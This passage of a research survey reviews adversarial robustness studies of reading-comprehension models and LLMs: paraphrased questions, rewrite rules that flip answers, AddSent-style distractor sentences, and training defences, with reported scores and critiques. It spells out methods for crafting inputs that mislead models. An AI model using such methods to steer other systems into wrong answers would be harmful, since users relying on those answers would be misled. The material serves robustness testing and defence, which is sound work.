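On 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, targeted paraphrase lowered F1 from 89.96 to 84.55. Chance could explain a difference of at most about 3 points in a sample of this size, so the 5.4-point drop is real. Some answers also changed from wrong to right. Wu and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase may occasionally remove words that had distracted the model.

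It is less clear that the choice of words caused the drop. In the one example that Wu and colleagues print, the program rewrote the sentence containing the answer, which plain paraphrasing always left unchanged. If it did this throughout, rewriting that sentence might have lowered F1 even with no forbidden words. The program could also have reworded the answer itself, so that a model lost points even when it found the right place. Paraphrasing the same sentences with five random words forbidden would have separated these causes, but Wu and colleagues report no such test.

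### Whether a reader could still name Demaryius Thomas

The printed example comes from a passage about the Denver Broncos, an American football team. The question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?" The original sentence begins "Veteran receiver Demaryius Thomas led the team with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards". The paraphrase begins "The veteran earman Demaryius Thomas was leading a team of 1,304 yards". Both versions later mention that Emmanuel Sanders caught 76 passes. The model answered "Demaryius Thomas" on the original and "Emmanuel Sanders" on the paraphrase.

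"Earman" is not an English word. Perhaps the paraphraser could not use "receiver" and based a substitute on the telephone receiver, which is held to the ear. A reader can ignore this word, but losing the 105 receptions is a more serious error. The question shares "led", "with", "105" and "receptions" with the original sentence, and none of these words appear in the paraphrase.

A reader could still infer the answer, though not with certainty. A reception is a caught pass, so Sanders had 76 receptions and can't be the player with 105. Thomas is "leading a team", which makes him the best remaining candidate. But the paraphrase no longer states that anyone had 105 receptions, so a careful reader might reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer. "Emmanuel Sanders" is wrong either way. The example shows poor guessing from a damaged passage more than a failure to recognise a reworded fact.

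This kind of damage is probably common, because numbers have no synonyms. If a program forbids "105", the paraphraser has to write the number out in words or drop it, and names raise the same problem. Wu and colleagues note that many of the forbidden words also occur in the question, and factual questions contain many names and numbers. The method will therefore tend to delete the facts that a question asks about, unless the experimenter exempts names and numbers from the list.

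Wu and colleagues report no human check of the targeted paraphrases, and their figure of 83% for preserved meaning seems to refer to plain ones. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) paraphrased passages from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, using a program that rewrites sentences to fit a given structure. Human readers judged 15 of 50 sampled examples unanswerable, 13 of them because key information was missing. Structures further from the original gave more variety but even fewer valid examples, and the researchers left paraphrases out of their benchmark. If targeted paraphrasing made close to 30% of the SQuAD questions unanswerable, that alone could explain the loss of 5.4 points.

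### Close paraphrases of the question

Paraphrasing the question avoids most of these problems. The passage keeps all its facts, and a person can quickly compare two short questions. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) made two test sets of paraphrased questions from SQuAD's development set.

For one of them, they wanted paraphrases close to the original. They trained a network on about 630,000 pairs of similar questions from the websites WikiAnswers and Quora. The network takes a question and a suggested word or phrase, and writes a new question that should contain the suggestion. The suggestions came from PPDB, a database of millions of paraphrases. For example, the network produced "inconsistent with" and "not compatible with" for "incompatible with".

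Another program scored how similar each new question was to the original, and Gan and Ng kept those that scored above 0.95. Two crowdworkers then rated each of 3,000 paraphrases, judging the meaning to be the same in 78.1% of the ratings. Gan and Ng accepted a paraphrase only if both workers judged the meaning to be the same, and used no more than one per original question, which left 1,062. They did not use the models under test to select paraphrases, so the resulting error rate is an estimate for ordinary rewording, at least of the kind this network produces.

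Even a tiny change in a question's wording can make a model answer incorrectly. One passage includes the words "the growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe flattened". A model correctly answered "flattened" when the question was "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", but it answered "growth" when "going on with" replaced "happening to".

The other test set has only 56 questions, which Gan and Ng wrote by hand to mislead the models. They looked for passages with a wrong answer of the right type, such as a second year or a second person, and reworded the question with words from near that wrong answer. One passage says that broadcasters have televised episodes of *Doctor Who* since 1963, and that filming for high-definition television (HDTV) began with a 2009 special. The original question was "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" The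 new one was "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The right answer is still 2009, but the new question shares "since" and "televised" with the passage's statement about 1963, and the model answered 1963.

Gan and Ng tested BERT, BiDAF and DrQA, another reading-comprehension model from before BERT. Each cell gives the score on the original questions and then on the reworded ones:

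| Test set | Score | BERT | DrQA | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,062 close paraphrases | Exact match | 83.62 → 79.85 | 67.33 → 65.25 | 67.80 → 63.84 |
| | F1 | 90.78 → 87.63 | 76.25 → 74.25 | 76.85 → 73.51 |
| 56 misleading questions | Exact match | 82.14 → 57.14 | 71.43 → 39.29 | 75.00 → 30.36 |
| | F1 | 89.31 → 63.18 | 81.02 → 48.94 | 81.55 → 38.30 |

BERT's exact-match score fell 3.8 points on closely paraphrased questions, over ten times the drop from paraphrased passages in the 2021 comparison. Two people had approved every paraphrase, so flaws in the test can explain few of these errors. BERT's score fell about as much as BiDAF's, although it started 16 points higher. BERT's higher accuracy on ordinary questions evidently did not make it less sensitive to their wording.

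The kind of rewording also matters. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, includes paraphrased questions on which models tend to change their answers. The paper examined 100 of these questions with ERNIE, a language model similar to BERT, and sorted the rewordings into types. Most of the changed answers occurred when the paraphrase added or removed a content word or combined several changes. Reordering words, swapping grammatical words and substituting synonyms accounted for fewer. Adding or removing a content word is also the change most likely to alter a question's meaning, so some of ERNIE's new answers may have been reasonable.

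On the 56 misleading questions, BERT's correct answers fell from 46 to 32, DrQA's from 40 to 22, and BiDAF's from 42 to 17. The drops isolate all three models' tendency to choose a wrong answer near words the passage shares with the question, because the passages didn't change and each question still had one right answer. They don't estimate how often users would get a wrong answer, because Gan and Ng used only passages that already contained a tempting alternative. Gan and Ng don't mention having anyone else check the questions, which would have been useful because some people might also answer "1963" if they read quickly.

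### Retraining on generated paraphrases

Gan and Ng suspected that SQuAD's training questions are too uniform in wording. They used their network to paraphrase them and added 25,000 of the paraphrases to the original training data. No one checked these paraphrases, and Gan and Ng accepted lower similarity scores than before to get more variety.

They made a separate batch for each test set. To imitate the misleading questions, a program looked in the passage for other names, dates or numbers of the same type as the answer, and offered the phrases around them to the network as suggestions. These are the exact-match scores before and after retraining:

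| Extra training questions | Model | Corresponding test set | Full development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrases | BERT | 79.85 → 80.89 | 84.02 → 83.76 |
| | DrQA | 65.25 → 67.33 | 69.04 → 68.74 |
| | BiDAF | 63.84 → 66.20 | 67.67 → 67.49 |
| Words from near a wrong answer | BERT | 57.14 → 69.64 | 84.02 → 83.33 |
| | DrQA | 39.29 → 41.07 | 69.04 → 67.93 |
| | BiDAF | 30.36 → 39.29 | 67.67 → 66.23 |

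After training with extra questions, BERT regained 1.0 of the 3.8 points it had lost on close paraphrases, BiDAF regained 2.4 of 4.0, and DrQA regained all 2.1. But the same network generated both the extra training questions and the test questions. Part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to that network's output, which wouldn't help with paraphrases written by people.

The misleading test questions are better evidence in this respect because Gan and Ng wrote them by hand. But there are so few that BERT's gain of 12.5 points amounts to 7 questions, BiDAF's to 5 and DrQA's to 1. Training the same network twice can give slightly different results, and Gan and Ng report only one score for each model. DrQA's gain could therefore easily be chance, though BERT's is probably real.

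Gan and Ng describe the drop in performance on the full development set as slight, but it looks larger when counted in questions. After training on questions that used words found near wrong answers, BERT answered about 73 fewer of the 10,570 ordinary questions correctly, and BiDAF about 152 fewer. If users rarely phrase questions misleadingly, this training could lose a system more correct answers than it gains. Later researchers have tried other defences on the same two test sets.

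### Replacement rules that work on many questions

Gan and Ng's paraphrases each apply to a single question. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for rules, such as replacing "What is" with "What's", that change a model's answers to many questions.

They begin with single paraphrases, which they produce by back-translation. A program translates the question into Portuguese and French and then back into English, which gives many possible wordings with a probability for each. To decide whether a wording $x'$ keeps the meaning of the original $x$, they compare its probability with the probability of getting the original back unchanged:

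$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

Dividing the paraphrase's probability by that of the unchanged question makes scores comparable across questions. Suppose a question returns unchanged with a probability of 0.2 and as a certain paraphrase with a probability of 0.1, which gives a score of 0.5. Another question has dozens of good paraphrases, so the probability is spread across them and the two probabilities are only 0.02 and 0.01. The score is still 0.5, although the paraphrase is ten times less probable.

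Ribeiro and colleagues count a paraphrase as equivalent if its score is at least 0.0008, a threshold they chose to match crowdworkers' judgments as closely as possible. The threshold is lenient, since a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. If an equivalent paraphrase changes the model's answer, they call it a semantically equivalent adversary.

The next step turns single cases into rules. If "Which color is it?" changes the answer to "What color is it?", a program proposes several rules that would explain the change:

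- replace "What" with "Which";
- replace "What color" with "Which color";
- replace "What" with "Which" before any noun.

The program then discards rules that, according to the score, preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. The simplest of the three fails this test, since it would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules, it repeatedly picks the one that adds the most new errors, so the final list is short and has little overlap.

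For reading comprehension, Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to BiDAF. They give the share of previously correct answers that a rule makes incorrect:

| Rule | Example question | Answer before | Answer after | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is" or "What has" → "What's" | What is the NASUWT? | Trade unions | Teachers in Wales | 2% |
| "What" → "Which" before a noun | What health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | nervous breakdown | relations | 1% |
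| "What" → "So what" before a verb | What is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching | educational institutions | 2% |
| "What" → "And what" before a past-tense verb | What did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor | laboratory | 2% |
| "?" → "??" | How long is the Rhine? | 1,230 km | more than 1,050,000 | 3% |

These percentages don't show how often a rule flips the model's answer when it applies. Nie (2019), in a Stanford reading-group post about the paper, gives an example from questions about images. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2% of answers, but if only 2.2% of the questions contain the word, the rule flipped the answer every time it applied. The doubled question mark applies to almost every question, so its true rate is close to 3%, and it may be the least harmful rule in the table. If a fifth of the questions have "what" before a past-tense verb, then "And what" flips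 the answer on about 10% of those.

The counts also include some changed answers that are hardly mistakes. Contracting "What is" to "What's" in "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" changed the answer from "chum salmon" to "keta". The chum salmon's scientific name is *Oncorhynchus keta*, so a lenient grader might accept either.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed the method so that a person accepts or rejects each rule, but they tested this step only on questions about images and on film reviews, where people can judge an answer quickly. They recruited 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. The participants first wrote their own rules and then reviewed 20 generated ones for each task. On the image questions, their own rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers, while the generated rules they accepted flipped 14.2%. Writing rules took about 17 minutes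 and reviewing them took about 10.

But the participants accepted an average of only 8.7 of the 20 generated rules for images, compared with 17.3 of 20 for film reviews. Rejected rules include one that replaces "on" with "in", so that "What is on?" becomes "What is in?", and one that drops "on" after a verb. More than half of the image rules therefore passed the automatic check but not human review. Nobody reviewed the reading-comprehension rules in this way. The five in the table look harmless, but an unreviewed list would probably contain some that aren't.

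Ribeiro and colleagues applied four accepted rules to the training questions about images and retrained the model. The share of correct answers that these rules flipped fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. Fixed rules are easier to learn than open-ended paraphrases because the same changes appear in training and in the test.

### Counting a question only if every paraphrase succeeds

Average accuracy may not show how consistently a model answers reworded questions. For example, a model might be tested on 100 questions, each worded five ways, and get 80% right with each set of wordings. If it always fails on the same 20 questions, it answers the other 80 correctly in all five wordings. If it fails on a different 20 each time, it answers no question correctly in all five.

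Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, reported three scores that tell such cases apart. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model correctly answers paraphrase $j$ of question $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ questions and $k_i$ paraphrases of question $i$, the scores are:

$$\text{paraphrase accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}}{\sum_i k_i}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij} \qquad \text{any accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j c_{ij}$$

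Paraphrase accuracy is the average accuracy over all paraphrases. Robust accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers every paraphrase of it correctly, and "any accuracy" counts it if the model answers at least one correctly. In the imaginary test, all three scores are 80% if the model always fails the same 20 questions. If the failures rotate so that the model fails every question in some paraphrases but not all, paraphrase accuracy is still 80%, but robust accuracy is 0% and "any accuracy" is 100%.

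Other measures of consistency can miss this difference. *RoParQ* (2025) uses the standard deviation of accuracy across the variants of a question. If it calculates each wording's accuracy over the whole test, the standard deviation is zero in both imaginary cases, because every wording scores 80%.

Yu and colleagues tested factual questions without a passage, so the model had to answer from memory. The results therefore don't measure reading comprehension. A program paraphrased each question eight times, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, removed paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B before and after Yu and colleagues trained it further on paraphrased questions:

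| Questions | Training | Paraphrase accuracy | Robust accuracy | Any accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Before | 21.17% | 6.08% | 38.33% |
| | After | 26.36% | 16.93% | 35.44% |
| PopQA | Before | 14.30% | 3.79% | 24.32% |
| | After | 16.95% | 8.06% | 23.03% |

Before the extra training, Qwen could answer 38% of SimpleQuestions in at least one wording but only 6% in every wording, so it was reliable on about one in six of the questions it could answer at all. After the training, the proportion was nearly one in two. Average accuracy rose by only 5 points, which doesn't reflect most of this improvement. The share of questions the model could answer in at least one wording fell slightly, which fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that it became more consistent on facts it already knew and did not learn many new ones.

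They don't report results for a model trained on the original questions without paraphrases. The extra training questions came from SimpleQuestions, and practice with such questions might by itself make answers more consistent. Qwen's gain on PopQA, which supplied no training questions, makes it less likely that the model only adapted to one dataset, but doesn't show whether the paraphrases were necessary.

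Robust accuracy also depends on the paraphrases. Each additional paraphrase can lower the score but never raise it, so results with five paraphrases are not comparable to results with eight. Results from different paraphrasers are not comparable either. When Qwen3-8B wrote the paraphrases itself, they were often nearly identical to the question, and its robust accuracy on SimpleQuestions before training was 10.84% instead of 6.08%.

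The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5, was much less affected by paraphrasing. It answered 54.9% of SimpleQuestions correctly in their original wording. Of the questions it got right, a single paraphrase led to a wrong answer in 9.9% of cases, and at least one of five paraphrases did so in 26.0%. It answered about 41% of all the SimpleQuestions items correctly in both the original wording and every valid paraphrase. At least one of five paraphrases caused an error on 17.6% of the PopQA questions and 14.6% of the TruthfulQA questions that it had originally got right.

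These failure rates come from unusually difficult wordings. Yu and colleagues trained their paraphraser to make another model fail, and its instructions suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Few users ask questions like that. The training also rewards paraphrases that change a question's meaning but still pass DeepSeek's check. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek accepted 87.5% of single paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. That gap of about 4 points is large relative to GPT-5's error rate of 6.2% for a single paraphrase on the same dataset. A good part of GPT-5's apparent errors there could therefore be correct answers to a changed question, though the sample is too small for a firm estimate.

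Gan and Ng's reading-comprehension results give a range for how many questions BERT answered correctly in both wordings. BERT got 888 of the 1,062 original questions right and 848 of the close paraphrases. The number right in both wordings is therefore between 674 (63.5%), if the two sets of correct answers overlapped as little as possible, and 848 (79.8%), if every question it got right when paraphrased was also right in the original. The true figure is probably nearer the top, since most questions are easy or hard in any wording, but it is unlikely to be at the top because paraphrases sometimes help. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found this with multiple-choice science questions, where two open models lost 6 to 10 points overall even though some of their wrong answers became right.

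Gan and Ng could have calculated the stricter score because crowdworkers had rated two or three paraphrases of each question, though the test set included only one.

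## Added distractor sentences and why training on them did not generalise

Paraphrasing a sentence is the closest equivalent in language to adding faint noise to an image. Jia and Liang decided against it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which makes precise paraphrases hard to automate. Instead, they deliberately changed the passage's meaning by altering the question, turning it into a statement with a false answer, and adding that statement to the passage. The example is valid as long as the new sentence doesn't contradict the correct answer.

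The distractor sentence goes at the end of the paragraph. At the beginning, it would sit where readers expect the topic sentence, and in the middle, it could separate a pronoun such as "he" from the name it refers to.

### AddSent in four steps

Jia and Liang illustrate AddSent with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with near neighbours in GloVe. This gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program can't change any word, it leaves the passage alone.
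2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer. For a person it is "Jeff Dean". The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software didn't recognise as a name of any particular kind, and the fake answer for those is "Central Park".
3. One of about 50 handwritten rules combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
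4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer. AddSent tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

AddOneSent skips this last search over at most five versions and uses a random one.

AddAny adds ten words that need not form a grammatical sentence. Its search makes up to six passes over them and stops as soon as the model's answer shares no word with the correct one. The result is gibberish with many words from the question. A variant, AddCommon, runs the same search but chooses only from the 1,000 most common English words, without adding the question's words to the candidates.

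### How much models and people lost

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. AddSent, which adds whichever of several distractor sentences lowers a model's score most, reduced their average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. The published scores for AddOneSent, which adds one of those sentences at random, average 46.6, so about three-quarters of the drop occurs without searching for the worst sentence.

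People did much better. Jia and Liang gave each passage to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. F1 fell from 92.6 on the original passages to 89.2 on AddOneSent. It fell to 79.5 on AddSent, but that figure is misleading because AddSent keeps the worst of up to five results, and people occasionally make mistakes on any text. If each group were right 95% of the time regardless of the added sentence, at least one of five independent groups would still be wrong on 23% of questions.

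The models were also more likely than people to take their wrong answers from the added sentence. When one of the four main models got a question right at first and wrong under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3%.

The AddSent examples were also cleaner than the word swaps in the 2021 comparison. Jia and Liang read 100 cases in which AddSent had misled a group of BiDAF models, and found only one added sentence that could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changes the meaning.

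The models held up better when the question repeated a phrase from the passage word for word, and when it was short. AddSent always changes at least one word, and in a short question the changed word may be the only important one. In a long question, many of the remaining words still match the distractor. This pattern would be expected of models that choose a sentence by counting shared words, and it is the over-stability described at the start.

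### Why an ensemble keeps its members' weakness

An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained copies of a model. Jia and Liang ran all their tests on single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of Match-LSTM, another model from 2016. These are the F1 scores:

| Test | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
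| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The BiDAF ensemble scored 4.5 points higher than the single model on the original passages but 0.1 points lower on AddSent. The larger test shows a similar pattern across the five of its sixteen entries that have both single and ensemble versions. Their ensembles gained 3.0 points on average on the original passages but only 0.5 on AddSent.

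Voting among copies of a model helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose three copies each get 30% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22% of questions, so the majority does better than any one copy. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is still wrong on 30%.

Copies of BiDAF learn from the same training questions, where the sentence that most resembles the question usually contains the answer. A distractor that exploits this pattern will mislead most copies into giving the same fake answer. Taking a majority vote then wouldn't help, even if the copies made errors independently. If each of three copies gives the fake answer 60% of the time, the majority will give it 65% of the time.

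AddCommon is different because a string of common words barely resembles the question. The search can probably lower a model's score only by finding words that trigger quirks one copy picked up in training and the others didn't. On AddCommon, ensembling raised BiDAF's score by 10.9 points and Match-LSTM's by 12.1, much more than on the original passages.

Jia and Liang didn't test this explanation directly, but they did try word sequences found for one model on others. AddAny sequences that lowered the single BiDAF model's F1 to 4.8 lowered its ensemble's only to 46.4. But when the search targeted the ensemble itself, F1 fell to 2.7. AddAny can use the question's words, so it can exploit the weakness that all the copies share. An ensemble therefore offers some protection against text prepared on a different model, but little against an attacker who can query the ensemble.

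### What BiDAF learned from the distractors

The obvious remedy is to show the model distractors during training. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on every training question, leaving out the crowdworkers because of the cost. They then trained BiDAF from scratch on the altered and original examples together, and trained a second copy on the original examples alone:

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained with distractors |
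|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on distractors recovered 35.6 of the 41 points that the model had lost on AddSent, but only 4.9 points on AddSentMod. The two test sets differ only superficially. AddSentMod puts the distractor first instead of last and uses new fake answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage".

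Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Those rules work on every altered training passage and don't require the model to detect that a sentence is about NBC when the question is about ABC. The unedited training sentences were often clumsy, which could have been a third clue but not the main one, because the retrained model also did well on AddSent's corrected sentences.

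### Varying the position and the fake answers

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which rule mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated them. They used a stronger version of BiDAF that includes ELMo, and made altered passages 20% of its training data. Their own recipe, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random position and takes the fake answer from another training question with an answer of the same type. These are the F1 scores:

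| Test | Original data | With AddSent | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| AddSent (distractor last) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor first | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor at a random position | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| AddSentMod (first, with new fake answers) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. Most of what the model had learned was therefore about the distractor's position. After training on AddSentDiverse, the model scored between 76 and 77.5 on all four tests. On AddSent, it did only slightly worse than the model trained on AddSent.

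Inserting the distractor at a random position works because a sentence's position then gives no clue to whether it contains the answer. Suppose a passage has five sentences, each equally likely to contain the answer. If the distractor always goes at the end, the sixth sentence never contains the answer. If it is equally likely to go in any of the six places, each of the six sentences has a one-in-six chance of containing the answer.

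Always placing training distractors in the middle worked nearly as well as placing them randomly. The resulting model scored 74.7 with the distractor last and 74.3 with it first, while one trained with distractors at the front scored 60.2 and 79.8, respectively. Wang and Bansal call random placement optimal on both tests. It had the best average, but on each test, models trained with distractors in that test's position scored two or three points higher.

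They also used WordNet to mark each word in the question or passage that had a synonym or antonym in the other. With these marks, training on AddSentDiverse left the score on original passages almost unchanged, at 84.5, and raised the AddSent score to 78.9. Without distractors in training, the marks made little difference, presumably because a model can overlook an antonym and still answer most ordinary SQuAD questions correctly. About two-thirds of the remaining AddSent errors were on questions the model also got wrong without a distractor.

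These good results show that the model no longer depends on position or on a short list of names. But all four tests use distractors built from the question by AddSent's rules, so the results don't show how the model would handle other kinds of distractors.

Training on distractors can also worsen the opposite fault, over-sensitivity. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, tested BERT on examples with some words replaced by synonyms. After ordinary training, its F1 was 73.1. When the only perturbed examples in training were those whose meaning had changed, taken from AddSent and the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, F1 fell to 26.4. The unanswerable questions may explain part of this drop, since BERT could have learned to decline to answer whenever the wording of the question and passage differed.

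After training on both kinds of perturbation, BERT improved on both, scoring 76.5 on synonyms and 84.1 on changed meanings, up from 48.8. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 82.7 to 79.0. The two older models that Zhou and colleagues tested got worse on synonyms. Their conclusion that training on perturbed examples can't fix both faults at once therefore holds for the older models but not for BERT.

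### Training on small changes to embeddings

"Adversarial training" can also mean something quite different. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, left every word in place and shifted the embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. If $x$ stands for the embeddings of the whole input and $g$ for the gradient of the error with respect to them, the shift is

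$$r = \epsilon\,\|x\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

The fraction $g/\|g\|$ supplies only a direction, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the shift relative to the embeddings. For SQuAD, Yang and colleagues set it to 0.01, or 1%. At each training step, the model learns from both $x$ and $x + r$. Their best version of BERT also used a related method that doesn't need correct answers, with unanswerable questions as extra text. It was never trained on distractor sentences:

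| Test | BERT, F1 | With embedding changes, F1 | Share of missing F1 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 91.4 | 92.4 | 12% |
| AddOneSent | 71.1 | 72.5 | 5% |
| AddSent | 61.0 | 63.5 | 6% |

The last column divides each gain by the distance between BERT's score and 100. The gain in points is largest on AddSent, where BERT also had the most room to improve. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains on distractors mostly to better reading in general and see no specific protection against distractors, which fits these shares.

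The method's limited effect is unsurprising, because shifting the embeddings by 1% adds only slight uncertainty to each word, whereas a distractor adds a competing sentence of ordinary words. The method probably helps instead by improving the embeddings of rare words, which get little training otherwise. On SQuAD 2.0, it raised F1 by 2.2 points on examples with the most rare words and by 0.9 on those with the fewest.

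BERT's starting score is more striking than the gain. It scored 61.0 on AddSent without any special training, while the best of the sixteen models in 2017 scored 46.6.

### Distractors and newer models

The 2017 scores are therefore long out of date, but the weakness has not disappeared. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) tested ELECTRA, a 110-million-parameter successor to BERT. After ordinary training, ELECTRA's exact match score was 85.5% on SQuAD and 68.9% on AddSent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports that models with up to 405 billion parameters scored substantially lower on Jia and Liang's examples than on SQuAD.

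Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA on AddSent examples, and it scored 88.4% on AddSent. They didn't test it with the distractor moved or the fake answers changed, so it may have learned to handle only this form of distractor, as BiDAF had in 2017. The test data may also have overlapped with the training data. They trained on 10,570 SQuAD examples, exactly the size of the development set, and ELECTRA's score on ordinary SQuAD questions rose by 4.5 points, an unusually large gain for a model that had already trained on SQuAD.

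*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to AddSent, added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of medical multiple-choice questions about patients. In one case, the sentence mentions that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model switches its answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer.

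A language model wrote several candidate sentences for each wrong option, and Hong and colleagues kept the one that misled a reference model most. Scores therefore fell more than they would have with random sentences. But the chosen sentences also misled all nine other models, even though the selection used only the reference model. AddSent's sentences likewise misled models they weren't chosen for.

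Systems that search for documents and answer from them encounter distractors even without an attacker. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how likely a model is to answer from an irrelevant passage instead of declining as instructed. Better search programs returned more distracting irrelevant passages, presumably because passages that look relevant to the search program also look relevant to the answering model. The same passages tended to distract different models, so combining models in an ensemble is less likely to correct these errors.

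Such text also lowers the scores of larger models. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that four fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 91.1 to 77.0 on questions that require several facts. In *Bactrainus* (2025), giving Llama 3.1 all the candidate paragraphs instead of only the necessary sentences lowered F1 by 17.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 21.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. With all the paragraphs, the larger version scored only 1.4 points higher than the smaller one.

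Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared random documents with distractors written for the question. These are the scores of three models from 2025, all of which reason at length before answering, on two sets of questions that require combining documents:

| Model | Questions | No distractor | Random document | Written for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
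| | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| | MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

Random documents had almost no effect on Gemini's score, but targeted ones lowered it by about 50 points. The same kind of text lowered the other two models' scores much less, so neither a model's size nor its score on clean text predicts how well it will handle distractors. The 50-point drop may also overstate Gemini's mistakes. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the question, but this would not necessarily remove ones that contradicted the answer. If some distractors stated a false answer as fact, a person could not always have known which document to believe.

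### Newer attempts at a defence

Training on distractors still gives mixed results. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples with distractors, and its average score on targeted distractors fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding it for correct answers raised the average to 31.5, and also rewarding it for finding the useful information in its reasoning raised it to 33.4. Amiraz and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. Training on especially distracting passages improved accuracy by up to 7.5% over training on ordinary search results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a model's factual accuracy by 30–40%, but by only 10% after training on questions with irrelevant text. This improvement resembles the gain on AddSent in 2017, and a test with a different kind of irrelevant text would show whether it also fails to generalise.

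Hong and colleagues ran this kind of check on a defence that involves no retraining. Earlier work had linked distraction to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that let one word draw on others. Switching these heads off raised the average accuracy of four models on distractor questions from 40.8% to 58.8%. When the researchers then added sentences that pointed to the correct option, the models got 78.5% right with the heads on and 32.9% with them off. With the heads off, the models avoided whatever the added sentence pointed to, much as BiDAF had avoided "Jeff Dean", rather than ignoring the sentence.

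Blocking all attention to the added sentence worked in both cases, with accuracies of 64.4% and 65.0%, close to the level without a distractor. In practice, though, the distractor isn't labelled. EXCISE therefore blocks each sentence in turn to find the one that the current answer depends on most. That sentence could describe a vital symptom, so EXCISE removes it only if the model's internal representation of it is unusually different from that of the rest of the case. This recovered 16.7 to 22.8 points of accuracy on three models, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions without a distractor.

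A check that catches a remark about a parrot in a medical history might well miss the distractors that AddSent produces. A distractor about NBC in a passage about ABC, for example, would fit in much better.

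## Training on perturbed text and voting among models

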